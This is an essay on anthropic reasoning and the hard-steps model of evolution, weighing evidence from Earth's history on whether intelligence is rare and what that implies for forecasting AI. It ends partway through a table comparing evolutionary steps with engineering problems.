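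In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) divide the probability of the observed history by the probability that all the necessary steps finish while the planet is habitable. With this correction, which Whitmire does not make, the likelihood never falls to zero, however improbable the steps are.

Whitmire's conclusion also applies only to the origin of life. The same calculation for intelligence would again give 91%, but it would fit the facts less well, since intelligence took most of the time available on Earth to evolve.

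### Multiplying existence by selection

Brewer, Lewis and Goodman keep Neal's insistence on using all your memories, but add the sampling step that Neal left out. In full indexical conditioning, the probability that someone exactly like you exists is multiplied by the probability of picking that person from the reference class. Brewer and colleagues illustrate it with Alice, who was born in Wales and has no idea how many people live there or in the USA. Each Welsh person has the same tiny chance, ε, of being exactly like her, so the two terms are

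(ε × Welsh population) × 1 ÷ (Welsh population + US population)

Apart from the constant ε, this is the Welsh share of the combined population. If Alice starts out thinking every possible share is equally likely, her birth in Wales raises the probability that Wales is the larger country from 1/2 to 3/4. Wales is actually the smaller country, but Brewer and colleagues reply that any sound method will mislead some people with unusual data.

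They then enlarge the reference class to everyone in the United Kingdom and North America. The formula now gives the Welsh share of this larger group, which equals the UK's share of the group multiplied by the Welsh share of the UK. Alice's birth is evidence for a higher value of both, and the wider class has only added another proportion to the calculation. Brewer and colleagues conclude that the choice of class makes no substantive difference, provided that the class is large enough for the question. If Alice wants to know what share of the UK is Welsh, her class must include the whole UK. If it includes only her, the selection term disappears and she is using Neal's method.

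When considering how abundant life is, they choose conscious observers as the class. If there are M of them, the existence term is εM and the selection term is 1/M, so M cancels. They therefore find that our existence is neutral evidence about abundance, unless observers would probably not have arisen at all.

Their condition about size creates a problem when the question is how often life leads to intelligence. By analogy with the UK, the reference class should seemingly include living things on planets where intelligence never evolved. If it contains all animals everywhere, the selection term hardly changes with the share of planets with life that produce intelligence, so it no longer cancels the existence term. The method then strongly favours the hypothesis that intelligence is not hard to evolve, as SSA does with the same class. This is an extension of their formula and not a result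 they report, but it suggests that the choice of reference class still matters for evolution even if it doesn't for Wales.

The method also doesn't escape the Doomsday Argument. Brewer and colleagues accept that your birth rank counts against a large human future in proportion to its size. They describe the effect as mild, but with Olum's figures it is the same factor of 1,000.

### Choosing instead of believing

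Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, sets the probabilities aside and looks for the right decision. Suppose that each person created in the coin toss example can buy a ticket that pays $1 if the coin fell tails. They are all in the same position, so whatever one decides, the others decide too. Someone who wants to maximize the group's total winnings should pay up to 99 cents, because a thousand people win on tails and only ten lose on heads. Someone who cares about average winnings should pay no more than 50 cents.

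The prices match the probabilities that SIA and SSA give for tails, but they differ because the buyers value different things. A follower of SSA who thinks tails is only 50% likely but counts everyone's winnings will also pay 99 cents. This illustrates Armstrong's observation that followers of the two rules can always make the same decisions while calculating different probabilities.

The approach extends to evolution if we replace rooms with planets. Suppose every civilisation must decide whether to invest in AI on the assumption that intelligence is easy to produce. Someone who cares about the total benefit across all civilisations should give extra weight to the non-hard hypothesis, because far more civilisations would gain from the choice if it is true. Someone who cares about the average benefit should not give it that extra weight. Neither person learns how probable the hypothesis is,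 so the theory is little help to a forecaster trying to predict when AGI will arrive.

A forecaster can still divide their confidence between the rules. *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith both point out that nobody should be completely sure of SIA, and that even its supporters should therefore take experiments seriously. Suppose someone starts at even odds on hard and non-hard intelligence, and splits their confidence equally between SIA and a neutral form of SSA. The probability of non-hard intelligence rises to nearly 100% under SIA and stays at 50% under SSA. The average is about 75%, or odds of 3 to 1, which ordinary biological evidence could easily strengthen or overturn.

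## What does the timing of evolution on Earth say about difficulty?

The simplest biological evidence about how hard intelligence was to evolve is how long it took. Life began on Earth about 4 billion years ago, but human intelligence appeared only very recently. The Sun is slowly getting brighter, and by most estimates it will make Earth uninhabitable for complex life in about a billion years. Human intelligence therefore appeared roughly four-fifths of the way through Earth's habitable period.

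Brandon Carter, the physicist behind the Doomsday Argument, took this late arrival as a sign that intelligence is very hard to evolve. His SSA-style reasoning relies on very little biology because it mostly compares two lengths of time.

### Carter's coincidence

*The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution* (Carter, 1983) compares two lengths of time. The first is the lifetime of a star like the Sun, about 10 billion years. The second is the time evolution would typically need to produce intelligence on a suitable planet, given unlimited time. The amount of hydrogen in the star determines the first and biology determines the second, so there is no obvious reason for them to be similar. The second could be much shorter than the first, about the same, or much longer.

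If evolution typically needed much less time than the star provides, intelligence would appear early, and we would probably find ourselves orbiting a younger Sun than we do.

If the two times are about equal, our arrival date is unsurprising, but it would be a coincidence for two unrelated processes to take about the same time. Carter thought such a coincidence very unlikely.

If evolution typically needs much *more* time than a star allows, almost every planet becomes uninhabitable before intelligence appears. On the rare planets where intelligence does appear, it must do so before then, so the inhabitants find that evolution took about as long as their star allows. This matches what we find on Earth without requiring a coincidence. Carter concluded that this third possibility is probably correct and that intelligence is rare.

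Our late arrival is good evidence against the first possibility. The choice between the other two depends on how unlikely the coincidence is, which we cannot learn from the date itself. Someone who thinks the typical time could be anything from a few minutes to 10^19 years should be very reluctant to accept that it happens to be near 5 billion years, but a biologist who already expects major changes to take hundreds of millions of years should be much less reluctant.

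### The arithmetic of hard steps

Carter also proposed a model in which intelligence requires a series of steps in a fixed order, and n of them are hard. Whether a step is hard depends on the time available. *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (Carter 2007) gives the example of throwing two sixes in a row, which is likely in hundreds of throws but unlikely in a dozen.

Suppose that each hard step, once the previous one is complete, has a small constant chance λ of happening in each billion years. Because λ is so small, a step is almost equally likely to happen at any moment in the window. Every set of dates in the right order is therefore about as probable as every other, with a probability proportional to λ₁ × λ₂ × … × λₙ. Adding up all the possible sets of dates in a window of length T gives

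chance of finishing by T ≈ λ₁λ₂…λₙ × Tⁿ ÷ n!

If intelligence requires n hard steps, the chance that it evolves grows as the nth power of the time available. With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable for twice as long is 64 times as likely to produce intelligence.

Now consider only the planets that succeed. To find the chance that one of them had already finished by some earlier time t, divide the formula for t by the formula for T. Everything except the times cancels:

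chance of having finished by t, given success by T = (t/T)ⁿ

The average finishing time is then nT/(n + 1), which leaves an average of T/(n + 1) before the window closes. At least L remains if the last step happened before T − L, and the chance of that is

(1 − L/T)ⁿ

If the window is 5.5 billion years long and 1.1 billion years remain, the chance of having at least that much time left with seven hard steps is 0.8⁷, or about 21%. The table shows the same calculation for other numbers of steps.

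| Hard steps | Average time left (billion years) | Chance of at least 1.1 billion years left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.75 | 80% |
| 2 | 1.83 | 64% |
| 4 | 1.10 | 41% |
| 7 | 0.69 | 21% |
| 12 | 0.42 | 7% |
| 100 | 0.05 | about 1 in 5 billion |

A species that needed a hundred hard steps would almost certainly have arrived just before Earth became uninhabitable. We arrived earlier than that, so if the model is right, human evolution included at most a dozen or so hard steps, and the brain did not need hundreds of separate, very improbable innovations. But the formula no longer contains the λs, so the dates put no limit on how improbable each step was.

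Hanson (1998), in *The Great Filter*, illustrates this with locks. You have one hour to open five locks in order, by trial and error. They have one, two, three, four and five dials, with ten numbers on each, so the expected times are 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. You will nearly always fail, since the chance of opening all five in time is only about 1 in 10,000. In the rare cases where you succeed, the average times are:

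| Lock | Expected time (hours) | Average time when all five open within the hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 dial | 0.01 | 0.0096 |
| 2 dials | 0.1 | 0.075 |
| 3 dials | 1 | 0.20 |
| 4 dials | 10 | 0.24 |
| 5 dials | 100 | 0.24 |

An average of 0.24 hours is also left over. The easy locks take about their usual time. The two hardest take equally long, even though one is ten times as hard as the other, because the deadline excludes every attempt in which a hard lock took a typical amount of time and leaves only the lucky ones. If the last lock had ten dials and an expected time of ten million hours, success would be about 100,000 times rarer, but the successful attempts would look the same.

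For the same reason, a step that took evolution 500 million years on Earth might usually take 10 billion years or 10^100 years. The record can show that a step was not hard if it happened very quickly, but we can't use it to rank the hard steps by difficulty.

The model is crude, but its result holds under some changes. Overcoming Bias' *New Hard Steps Results*, a post by Hanson, describes how the statistician David Aldous extended it to evolution along many branching routes, and to steps whose chance of success increases steadily with time. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) notes that researchers have used the same mathematics to describe cancer since 1953. A human cell typically needs six or seven mutations to become cancerous, each of which would usually take far longer than a lifetime. Because the body has about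 30 trillion cells, roughly 40% of people still develop cancer, and the risk rises with age as a power law. Doctors can check this model against the many people who stay healthy, but nobody has observed the planets where evolution failed to complete the steps.

### How many hard steps?

Carter first estimated that there were one or two hard steps. The Earth was nearly 5 billion years old, and he thought it might stay habitable for about as long again. The expected time left after n hard steps is T/(n + 1), where T is the length of the habitable window, so having half the window left gives n = 1.

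Later climate models cut Earth's remaining habitable time to about a billion years, which raised estimates of the number of hard steps, n. Watson's *Implications of an anthropic model of evolution for emergence of complex life* put n below 10, with a best guess of four. In 2007 Carter preferred five or six, within a range of four to eight. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite an analysis by David Waltham in which models with up to 12 steps fell within a 95% confidence interval.

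The gaps between events in the fossil record provide a second estimate, because the model predicts that these gaps and the time left over will have the same average length. Hanson and colleagues used a window of 5.4 billion years, set 5.4/(n + 1) equal to each of two intervals, and solved for n, the number of hard steps. The 1.1 billion years that they think remain give n = 3.9. The roughly 0.4 billion years between the first habitable conditions and the first life give n = 12.5. Their middle estimate was at least six steps.

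It is harder to say which events were the hard steps. Carter's list in 2007 was:

1. the origin of life, too early to date
2. photosynthesising bacteria, about 3.5 billion years ago
3. eukaryotes, whose cells have a nucleus, perhaps 2.5 billion years ago
4. sexual reproduction, about 1.2 billion years ago
5. large multicellular animals, about 0.6 billion years ago
6. humans

The roughly even spacing of these dates, which Carter considered further support for the model, is weak support. The model predicts equal gaps only on average, and in any one history they should vary by nearly as much as their average length. Carter's gaps range from about 0.6 to 1.3 billion years, so they vary less than that. The choice of milestones may explain this, and it was also the problem with Moravec's forecast. In 1998 Hanson began with five roughly equal periods in much the same record, and after allowing for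 environmental changes he arrived at seven to nine steps. Biologists think that multicellular life arose independently more than 40 times, which suggests that multicellularity itself was not hard to evolve, even if animals were.

The estimates could also fall again. Kipping (2025), in *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, mentions recent work estimating that the biosphere could last up to 1.8 billion more years. With 1.8 billion years left, the window would be about 6.2 billion years long, and setting T/(n + 1) equal to the remaining time would give between two and three hard steps. Carter had already said that two steps would be a better bet than five or six if 2 billion years or more remained.

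Red dwarfs, the smallest stars, last for about a trillion years, some 200 times as long as Earth's habitable window. Under the rule that success grows as Tⁿ, a red dwarf planet as suitable as ours would be about 40,000 times as likely to produce intelligence if there are two hard steps, and more than a billion times as likely if there are four. Yet we orbit a much shorter-lived star. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore predict that something makes red dwarf planets at least 10,000 times less hospitable to complex life. Climate models could help test this prediction.

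Hanson and colleagues offer a different explanation. They calculate that more than 99% of advanced life should appear after today, unless there were fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years. They suggest that we might be this early because expanding civilisations will soon fill the universe and leave no room for others to appear later. Both explanations are possible, but each adds a large claim about the universe to keep the model.

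### How improbable were the steps?

Carter and Hanson assumed that the steps were hard and estimated how many there were. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues instead chose four candidate steps in advance and used the dates to estimate how long each would usually take. The candidates were the origin of life, eukaryotes, sexual reproduction, and human intelligence with language.

"The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life Is Rare" keeps Carter's assumption that each step has a constant chance of happening per unit of time. The window for these steps opens when the oceans form, 4.2 billion years ago in the main version, and closes a billion years from now. The paper dates the origin of life to 3.8 billion years ago, eukaryotes to 1.8 billion, sexual reproduction to 1.2 billion, and intelligence to the present.

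The prior for the expected waiting times is *log-uniform*, which means it gives each tenfold range the same probability. An expected wait of 1 to 10 billion years is as probable as one of 10 to 100 billion. This is a standard way to represent not knowing even the order of magnitude. The prior runs from about 10^-14 billion years (a few minutes, roughly how long a fast bacterium takes to divide) to 10^10 billion years.

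They then updated the probabilities using the dates and corrected for the selection effect. For each threshold, the table shows the probability that the expected wait is short enough to give intelligence a chance above that threshold of evolving in time.

| Chance of intelligence in time | Two steps: before | Two steps: after | Four steps: before | Four steps: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| above 1 in 100 | 42% | 2.6% | 18% | 0.03% |
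| above 1 in 10^12 | 66% | 25% | 39% | 1.4% |
| above 1 in 10^24 | 94% | 68% | 71% | 11% |

The two steps in the second and third columns are life and intelligence. The probability that a planet like the Earth had more than a 1% chance of producing intelligence was 42% before taking the dates into account and 2.6% afterwards. Almost a third of the probability then fell on chances below 1 in 10^24. If the chance is that low, we are probably alone in the observable universe, which has roughly 10^24 stars. Adding more steps made the result more pessimistic.

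Most of the apparent strength of these numbers as evidence that intelligence is hard to evolve comes from the prior. We can see this in a simplified version that treats the whole route to intelligence as a single step, which took 4.2 billion years of a 5.2-billion-year window, and keeps the same prior, which covers 24 powers of ten. Any expected wait below about 500 billion years gives a chance of success within the window above 1%, and about 70% of the prior falls in that range.

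The dates rule out nearly all expected waits for intelligence much shorter than a billion years, because with such short waits it would have appeared long ago. This removes more than half the prior probability. Among longer waits, the dates are almost no help in distinguishing 100 billion years from 10^10 billion, because if intelligence did evolve, the dates would look the same in either case. Only about 23% of the remaining probability lies below 500 billion years.

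Even with the same dates, the 23% figure depends on the longest wait allowed. It falls to about 2% if the upper limit is 10^100 billion years and rises to nearly 90% if the limit is a trillion years.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge this and calculate how low the limit on each step's expected wait would have to be to overturn their result. For there to be a 50% probability that the chance of intelligence evolving is above 1%, the limit would have to be about 60 billion years with two steps, or 10 billion with four. They consider such limits unrealistically low.

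Some evolutionary steps may have been hard because they needed a rare combination of parts. If a change requires N yes-or-no features to be right at once, each random try has a 2^-N chance of finding it, which quickly becomes extremely small as N grows. For example, a protein made of 300 units could fold into more than 10^285 shapes, and finding a particular one at random would take vastly longer than the age of the universe.

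But real proteins usually fold in seconds, because evolution has selected sequences that guide them towards the right shape. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues make this point, but reply that no selection existed before life began. That is a good reason to allow enormous waiting times for the origin of life, but a weaker one for brains, which evolved in populations already under selection. They suggest that language might have needed a particular combination of genes that were useless separately, but they also cite researchers who think it evolved gradually, as eyes did. As with Wright's landscape, the question is whether a smooth path led upwards. Someone who thinks there was such a path should set the limit on waiting times far below 10^10 billion years; otherwise, the limit can be as high as they like.

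Better dates would not help much in estimating how hard these steps were. Even if eukaryotes were 3 billion years old, the expected waits could still be more than a trillion years. When the calculation allowed for uncertainty about when life and eukaryotes appeared, the probability that the chance of both arising was above 1% rose only to 16%. Evidence that a step happened twice would be much more informative, because our existence requires only one occurrence. If we accept the self-indication assumption (SIA), however, the probability of very long expected waits becomes negligible.

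### Life's early start

Of all the steps in evolution, the origin of life is the one whose timing seems to suggest most strongly that it was easy, since it happened soon after the Earth became habitable. Spiegel and Turner (2011) examined the strength of this evidence in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*. If intelligence needs billions of years to evolve after life begins, intelligent observers must live on a planet where life began fairly early, even if life usually begins late or not at all.

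They compared how well the early date fits a very fast and a very slow origin of life. If life usually begins quickly, an early date is nearly certain. If it is extremely slow, it could have begun at any time that still left room for observers to evolve, so the chance of an early date is the fraction of that period that counts as early. In their optimistic case, life appeared within the first 0.2 billion years of a possible 3 billion, which favours the fast hypothesis by 3 ÷ 0.2, or 15 to 1. In a conservative case, the two periods were 0.8 and 0.9 billion years, so the evidence barely favoured the fast hypothesis, at 1.1 to 1. They concluded that the early start was consistent with life being extremely rare and that the answer depended largely on the choice of prior.

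Spiegel and Turner had to assume how long intelligence takes to evolve. Kipping (2020), in *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival*, treated this as unknown too and found the *minimum* odds in favour of a rapid origin, which apply when intelligence is very slow to evolve. Suppose the first evidence of life comes a time t after the window opens. If life begins quickly, only the date of intelligence is a matter of luck. That date is uncertain by about t, because life may have begun at any point before its first trace, so the probability of the observed history is t/T. If both steps are slow, life must also happen to begin within the first t, and the probability is 2(t/T)². Dividing one by the other gives

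minimum odds for a rapid origin = T ÷ 2t

In 2020, the odds were about 3 to 1 based on the oldest undisputed microfossils and about 9 to 1 based on more controversial chemical traces. Kipping revised the odds in 2025 after geneticists dated the last universal common ancestor, the most recent organism from which all present life descends, to 4.2 billion years ago. With t = 0.2 and T = 5.3, the odds become 13 to 1. They stay above 10 to 1, a conventional threshold for strong evidence, however much longer the biosphere lasts.

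This is better evidence than Spiegel and Turner had, though Kipping warns that the new date may turn out to be wrong and that Earth-like conditions may themselves be rare. The conclusion also depends on the prior. Someone who thought a rapid origin of life a thousand times less likely than a slow one should still think it about 77 times less likely after seeing this evidence.

The larger problem for the evolutionary argument is that a rapid origin of life does not make intelligence likely. It may even be slightly discouraging, because whatever delayed our arrival must then have come after life began, and the evolution of brains is one candidate. When Kipping applied the 2020 model to intelligence, the dates firmly ruled out a very fast process. Compared with the average over all possible rates, the hypothesis that intelligence would rarely evolve again was favoured by only about 3 to 2.

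Kipping found only a slight preference for rare intelligence, while Snyder-Beattie and colleagues found an overwhelming one, mainly because they used different priors. Kipping's prior is spread over the fraction of repeated Earth histories that would produce intelligence, with most weight near zero and one. It gives only about a 6% probability to a fraction below 1 in 100, and the dates raise this to about 10%. The log-uniform prior used by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues gives far more weight to tiny fractions, because they span so many powers of ten.

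Neither prior is based on knowledge of how brains evolve, so a forecaster should not use the 2.6% or the 3 to 2 as an estimate of how hard intelligence is. Both calculations also assume that each step's chance of happening stayed constant after the previous step. If animals had to wait for enough oxygen in the air, for example, some of the delay was not due to bad luck.

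## Were there any hard steps at all?

Carter assumes that the Earth was ready for each step as soon as the previous one was complete, so only bad luck could have delayed human intelligence. Geologists instead explain the delay by a lack of oxygen. The air contained almost none for about half of the planet's history, and too little for people to live for about nine-tenths of it.

In *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) use this history to argue that there may have been no hard steps. In their account, each major change happened fairly soon after the environment could support it, and humans arrived late because the Earth became fit for them late.

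### Waiting for the right conditions

Mills and colleagues asked what each of the five most commonly proposed hard steps required. Oxygen levels in the table are percentages of today's level.

| Step | What it needed | When the Earth could provide it | First evidence of the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | oceans, and an end to sterilising meteorite impacts | between 4.5 and 3.9 billion years ago | about 3.7 billion years ago |
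| Photosynthesis that releases oxygen | perhaps seas cooler than about 70°C, or more land and fresh water | disputed | before oxygen built up in the air, 2.4 to 2.2 billion years ago |
| Eukaryotes | 0.001% to 0.4% oxygen | by about 2.2 billion years ago | about 1.65 billion years ago |
| Animals | perhaps 0.1% to 1% oxygen | disputed | about 0.6 billion years ago |
| Humans | 53% to 59% oxygen, judging by the highest settlements | about 0.4 billion years ago | very recent |

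The table supports the claim that the last three steps could not have happened much earlier than the oxygen they needed. It gives less support to the claim that they followed soon after. By some estimates, the air held enough oxygen for animals hundreds of millions of years before any appear in the fossil record. Mills and colleagues mention an experiment that might explain this delay. Clusters of yeast grew much larger with no oxygen, or with 72% of today's level, but stayed small at 27%. A little oxygen may therefore have been worse than none for early multicellular life. Unlike yeast, however, the ancestors of animals probably had tiny beating hairs that could draw in oxygen-bearing water.

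Humans also took about 400 million years to appear after there was enough oxygen. That is quick compared with the age of the Earth, but it is weak evidence that intelligence was easy to evolve. Suppose the window for a species like ours opened 0.4 billion years ago and will close in a billion years, making it 1.4 billion years long. If intelligence is extremely improbable, then on the rare planets where it does appear, it is equally likely to appear at any point in that window. If it instead has a typical waiting time of about half a billion years, which fits our own arrival best, our date is only about a third more probable than in the first case.

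Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already tested the oxygen explanation more fully. In a revised model, land vertebrates could not evolve until oxygen was plentiful, which they dated to 0.8 billion years ago, and intelligence could not evolve until land vertebrates appeared, 0.34 billion years ago. These shorter waits made fast rates of evolution more probable, but over 60% of the posterior probability still fell on rates that give intelligence less than a 1 in 10^12 chance of evolving in time.

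Like the main result, the 60% figure depends heavily on the prior, so someone who rejects waiting times of up to 10^10 billion years can reject it too. The test shows that the remaining steps can still be hard even if oxygen accounts for much of the delay.

### Looking unique without being improbable

The other main reason to believe in hard steps is that each seems to have happened only once. Image-forming eyes evolved perhaps 40 times, so they cannot be very hard to evolve. But all living eukaryotes descend from one ancestor, and so do all animals. Mills and colleagues describe three ways a probable step could still seem to have happened only once.

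A second origin may have left no surviving descendants. Plants and algae make food from sunlight in structures called chloroplasts, which descend from bacteria that another cell captured more than a billion years ago. Biologists widely thought this had happened only once, but an amoeba called *Paulinella* captured a different photosynthetic bacterium about 100 million years ago. We know of three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella*, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If these amoebae had lived and died out before animals appeared, palaeontologists would almost certainly not recognise their fossils as a second origin. Some puzzling fossils that look like early eukaryotes could come from separate origins that left no descendants.

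The first group to evolve an ability may also take all the opportunities it creates. Two groups of bacteria evolved separate ways to harvest light. One uses the available light more efficiently and the other uses its protein more efficiently, which may leave no room for a third. Some writers suggest that the first oxygen-producing bacteria suppressed potential rivals in this way, and humans may have done the same to other intelligent species.

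An innovation can also destroy the conditions that made it possible, which the astrobiologists Dirk Schulze-Makuch and William Bains call "pulling up the ladder". Life probably had to begin in a world without oxygen, but photosynthesis later added oxygen to the air, so life could not easily begin again.

These explanations weaken the evidence for hard steps, but they aren't evidence against hard steps. If a second origin would have vanished or been blocked, we should expect to see only one whether the step was easy or hard. Some of the explanations are also disputed. Two biologists accept that several near-eukaryotes may have existed, but they reject as "ecologically naive" the idea that our ancestors outcompeted them.

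Mills and colleagues say they have not falsified the hard-steps model and do not consider *Homo sapiens* inevitable. Their alternative requires the changes in the environment to have been probable. They argue that once photosynthesis had evolved, oxygen was bound to build up, whether that took 100,000 years or hundreds of millions. If such changes were improbable, there would still be hard steps, but they would be geological.

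### Hanson's two challenges

Robin Hanson replied in *Life Without Hard Steps?*, which distinguishes four kinds of step that life might have to take:

- In an *enabling* step, some outside condition has to change first.
- In a *delay* step, a process takes a roughly fixed time to finish.
- In a *try-try* step, a search continues at a constant rate until it finds a rare solution. Carter's hard steps are try-try steps with very long expected waits.
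- In a *try-once* step, a system settles into one state and stays there for ever, and only some states allow further progress.

Hanson accepts that any one of the known changes could have been an enabling or delay step. His first challenge is that the changes are spaced fairly evenly. On dates from Mills and colleagues, the average gap between the five steps is 0.84 billion years, and the longest gap is only two or three times the shortest. The time left before the Earth becomes uninhabitable is also about a billion years. Hard steps would explain why all these periods are similar, which Hanson thinks would otherwise be a remarkable coincidence.

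The choice of milestones may again explain the even spacing, but the match with the time left is harder to dismiss, because the Sun's lifetime doesn't depend on which milestones we choose. The rise of oxygen depended on photosynthesis and perhaps on the slow cooling of the Earth's interior, neither of which is obviously connected to the Sun's brightness. A selection effect could explain the match if oxygen usually takes longer to build up than a planet stays habitable. Observers would then find themselves on the rare planets where oxygen built up just in time. Most planets with life would never produce intelligence, so intelligence would again be rare, but for geological reasons.

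Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, combines the two explanations. Photosynthesis evolved perhaps half a billion years before oxygen became a permanent part of the air, and eukaryotes appeared at least a billion years before large animals. Watson treats these delays as periods when the next hard step could not happen. If they add up to Δ, the expected time left after n hard steps in a window of length T becomes

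(T − Δ) ÷ (n + 1)

With 1.14 billion years left in a window of 5.7 billion years, the best fit without delays is four hard steps. With 1.5 billion years of delays, the best fit falls to about 2.7 steps. By the same formula, a single hard step would fit best if the delays totaled about 3.4 billion years.

Watson suggests that the hard steps were photosynthesis, probably eukaryotes, and humans. Oxygen-releasing photosynthesis is a good candidate because it evolved in only one group of bacteria, and every plant and alga acquired it from them. Eukaryotes are less certain because they appeared fairly soon after there was enough oxygen. Watson includes humans because a technological species could apparently have evolved at any time in the last 500 million years. Oxygen explains this last part of the delay least well, and it is the part that matters most to anyone trying to build intelligence.

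### Catastrophes and dead ends

Hard steps need not be evenly spaced if something can undo them. *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* (Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall, 2022) models a planet where intelligence requires six steps, each of which would typically take a thousand times as long as the planet stays habitable. In one version, a catastrophe sends life back to the beginning if it has completed only one or two of the steps.

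If catastrophes are frequent, the second and third steps must follow the first very quickly, or a catastrophe will undo the progress. Observers therefore evolve only on planets where the three steps happened close together. To those observers, the three steps look like one, so a history with six hard steps appears to have only four.

If complex life is more fragile than simple life, the hard steps get closer together towards the present. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall suggest that this may help explain why so much complexity appeared in the last 500 million years, including land animals, larger brains and language. Carter's original model allows only one or two hard steps in that period and no more than a dozen or so in total. Adding catastrophes to the model means there could be more, and several could have occurred in the evolution of the brain.

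Evolutionary dead ends can have a similar effect. Suppose that a useful step happens at rate λ, but that life falls into a permanent dead end at a much faster rate θ. The chance that the useful step happens first is

λ ÷ (λ + θ)

and when it does, the average wait is only 1 ÷ (λ + θ). With a useful step that typically takes a thousand planetary lifetimes and a dead end that typically takes a hundredth of one, life avoids the dead end on about 1 planet in 100,000. On those planets the step happens within about the first 1% of the time available. A very fast step can therefore also be a very improbable one, which would be impossible in Carter's model. The early start of life may be an example. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall speculate that other genetic codes might have been easier to reach but would have limited how complex life could become.

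They also considered whether catastrophes could replace hard steps altogether. They modelled a planet where intelligence required five fairly easy steps and had about a 97% chance of evolving in time without catastrophes. They then added catastrophes that became rarer over time. These could delay intelligence, but any steps that were safe from them still happened early. The catastrophes usually proposed are bursts of radiation from space, which mainly threaten life on land and in shallow water, so they cannot easily explain why eukaryotes and animals took so long to evolve in the sea. A lack of oxygen explains this delay better, because it would have affected life in the sea too.

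### The empty sky and try-once steps

Hanson's second challenge is that we see no civilisations spreading through space. He estimates that such a civilisation appears about once per million galaxies. Enabling and delay steps cannot easily explain this rarity, because they only take time, and a planet that stays habitable for long enough will complete them. So if there were no hard try-try steps, at least one try-once step must have been very improbable.

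Mills and colleagues suggest that a planet's starting conditions, such as its mass, composition and distance from its star, may include some try-once steps. On a planet with the wrong composition, for example, rocks and gases might use up oxygen as fast as photosynthesis produced it. But they predict that if there are no hard steps, oxygen-rich air and even signs of technology will be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough. Hanson objects that the main barrier must then lie ahead of us, a possibility Mills and colleagues do not explore. That conclusion need not follow if Earth-like planets are extremely rare.

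They could also deny that the silence needs much explanation, since astronomers have searched only a tiny part of the sky. *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox* (2026) partly supports this with a model in which life appears, develops and dies out at random, and we can detect it only within a certain distance. Across a wide range of assumptions, the median probability of contact was below 0.42 even when habitable planets were common. It was below 0.06 when life usually needed about 4.5 billion years to reach space. This makes it less surprising that we haven't detected civilisations that don't expand, but one that kept expanding would eventually come within range.

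Kipping thinks that the criticism by Mills and colleagues weakens Hanson's model of expanding civilisations, which assumes hard steps. However, the puzzle does not depend on that assumption, because Kipping's simpler model of self-copying probes leaves out hard steps and still implies that launches must be extraordinarily rare.

We cannot learn from the fossil record how improbable a try-once step was. If such a step succeeds on a fraction p of planets, it multiplies the chance of finishing by any given time by p, and p cancels along with the λs when we consider only the planets that succeed. A hard step still affects the dates, because it takes up part of the window and makes intelligence appear later, but a try-once step settled at the start adds no delay. For example, if only one planet in a trillion had a suitable composition, its inhabitants would find the same dates as if every planet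 did.

### What would separate the models?

Experts outside the dispute are cautious. In Nautilus' *We Might Not Be So Strange* (2025), the cosmologist Paul Davies calls the case "far from proven either way", and the astrobiologist Michael Wong says Mills and colleagues "don't make a slam-dunk case" but have probably done as well as anyone can at present.

The most promising test is to look for oxygen in the atmospheres of planets around other stars. If photosynthesis was a hard step, Watson expects that astronomers may find planets with simple microbes but will almost certainly not find any with oxygen-rich air produced by life. If there were no hard steps, such air should be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough. Oxygen can also build up without life, for example when a planet loses its hydrogen to space, so Watson recommends looking for methane as well. The two gases destroy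 each other, so finding both would suggest that living things keep replacing them.

Failing to find oxygen would be harder to interpret. It could mean that photosynthesis rarely evolves, that oxygen usually builds up too slowly, or that few planets start with the right composition.

Biologists can also test individual steps on Earth. Finding a second, independent origin of eukaryotes would show that they were not extraordinarily hard to evolve. So would finding an easy way for a simple cell to have acquired mitochondria, the structures that supply its energy. That discovery would contradict the prediction by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues that rare luck was part of the explanation. Better estimates of how much oxygen each step needed, and of when the Earth first had that much, would show how much of the delay was spent waiting for oxygen.

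None of these tests would show directly whether intelligence was hard to evolve. A planet could have plenty of oxygen and animals but no species that could build a telescope. To get evidence about that last step from other planets, astronomers would need to find signs of technology, such as chlorofluorocarbons, which are industrial gases with no known natural source.

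## Which evolutionary steps would make AI hard?

A step that was hard for evolution makes AI hard only if engineers must solve the same problem again. Engineers start with electricity, computers and several centuries of science, so they can skip much of what evolution had to do. Suppose that life begins on only one planet in 10^1000 but that brains evolve easily after that. Premise 2 of the evolutionary argument would be false, because human intelligence would be extremely hard for evolution to produce from scratch. But this would not make AI harder to build, because engineers don't have to start life.

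Shulman and Bostrom ask which problems engineers "cannot trivially bypass". Computers run on electricity, for example, so nobody has to reinvent the molecules that supply cells with energy, even though those molecules may account for much of evolution's work.

The criteria that biologists and physicists use to list hard steps in evolution can pick out steps that wouldn't make AI hard. Mills and colleagues describe three criteria that the physicists John Barrow and Frank Tipler proposed in 1986: a step must have happened only once, must depend on many genes, and must have been essential for an intelligent species. Photosynthesis that releases oxygen seems to meet all three, although it evolved in bacteria that aren't our ancestors. Engineers don't need to reproduce it to build AI, because computers can run on electricity.

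The table applies the engineering test to eight steps. The judgements about the last three are the most debatable.

| Step | What evolution had to produce | What engineers have | Must engineers solve it again? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | molecules that copy themselves and carry instructions | factories, and files that copy exactly | no |
| Photosynthesis | a way to capture energy from sunlight | electricity | no |
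| Complex cells | larger cells with a nucleus and an internal energy supply | computer chips | no |
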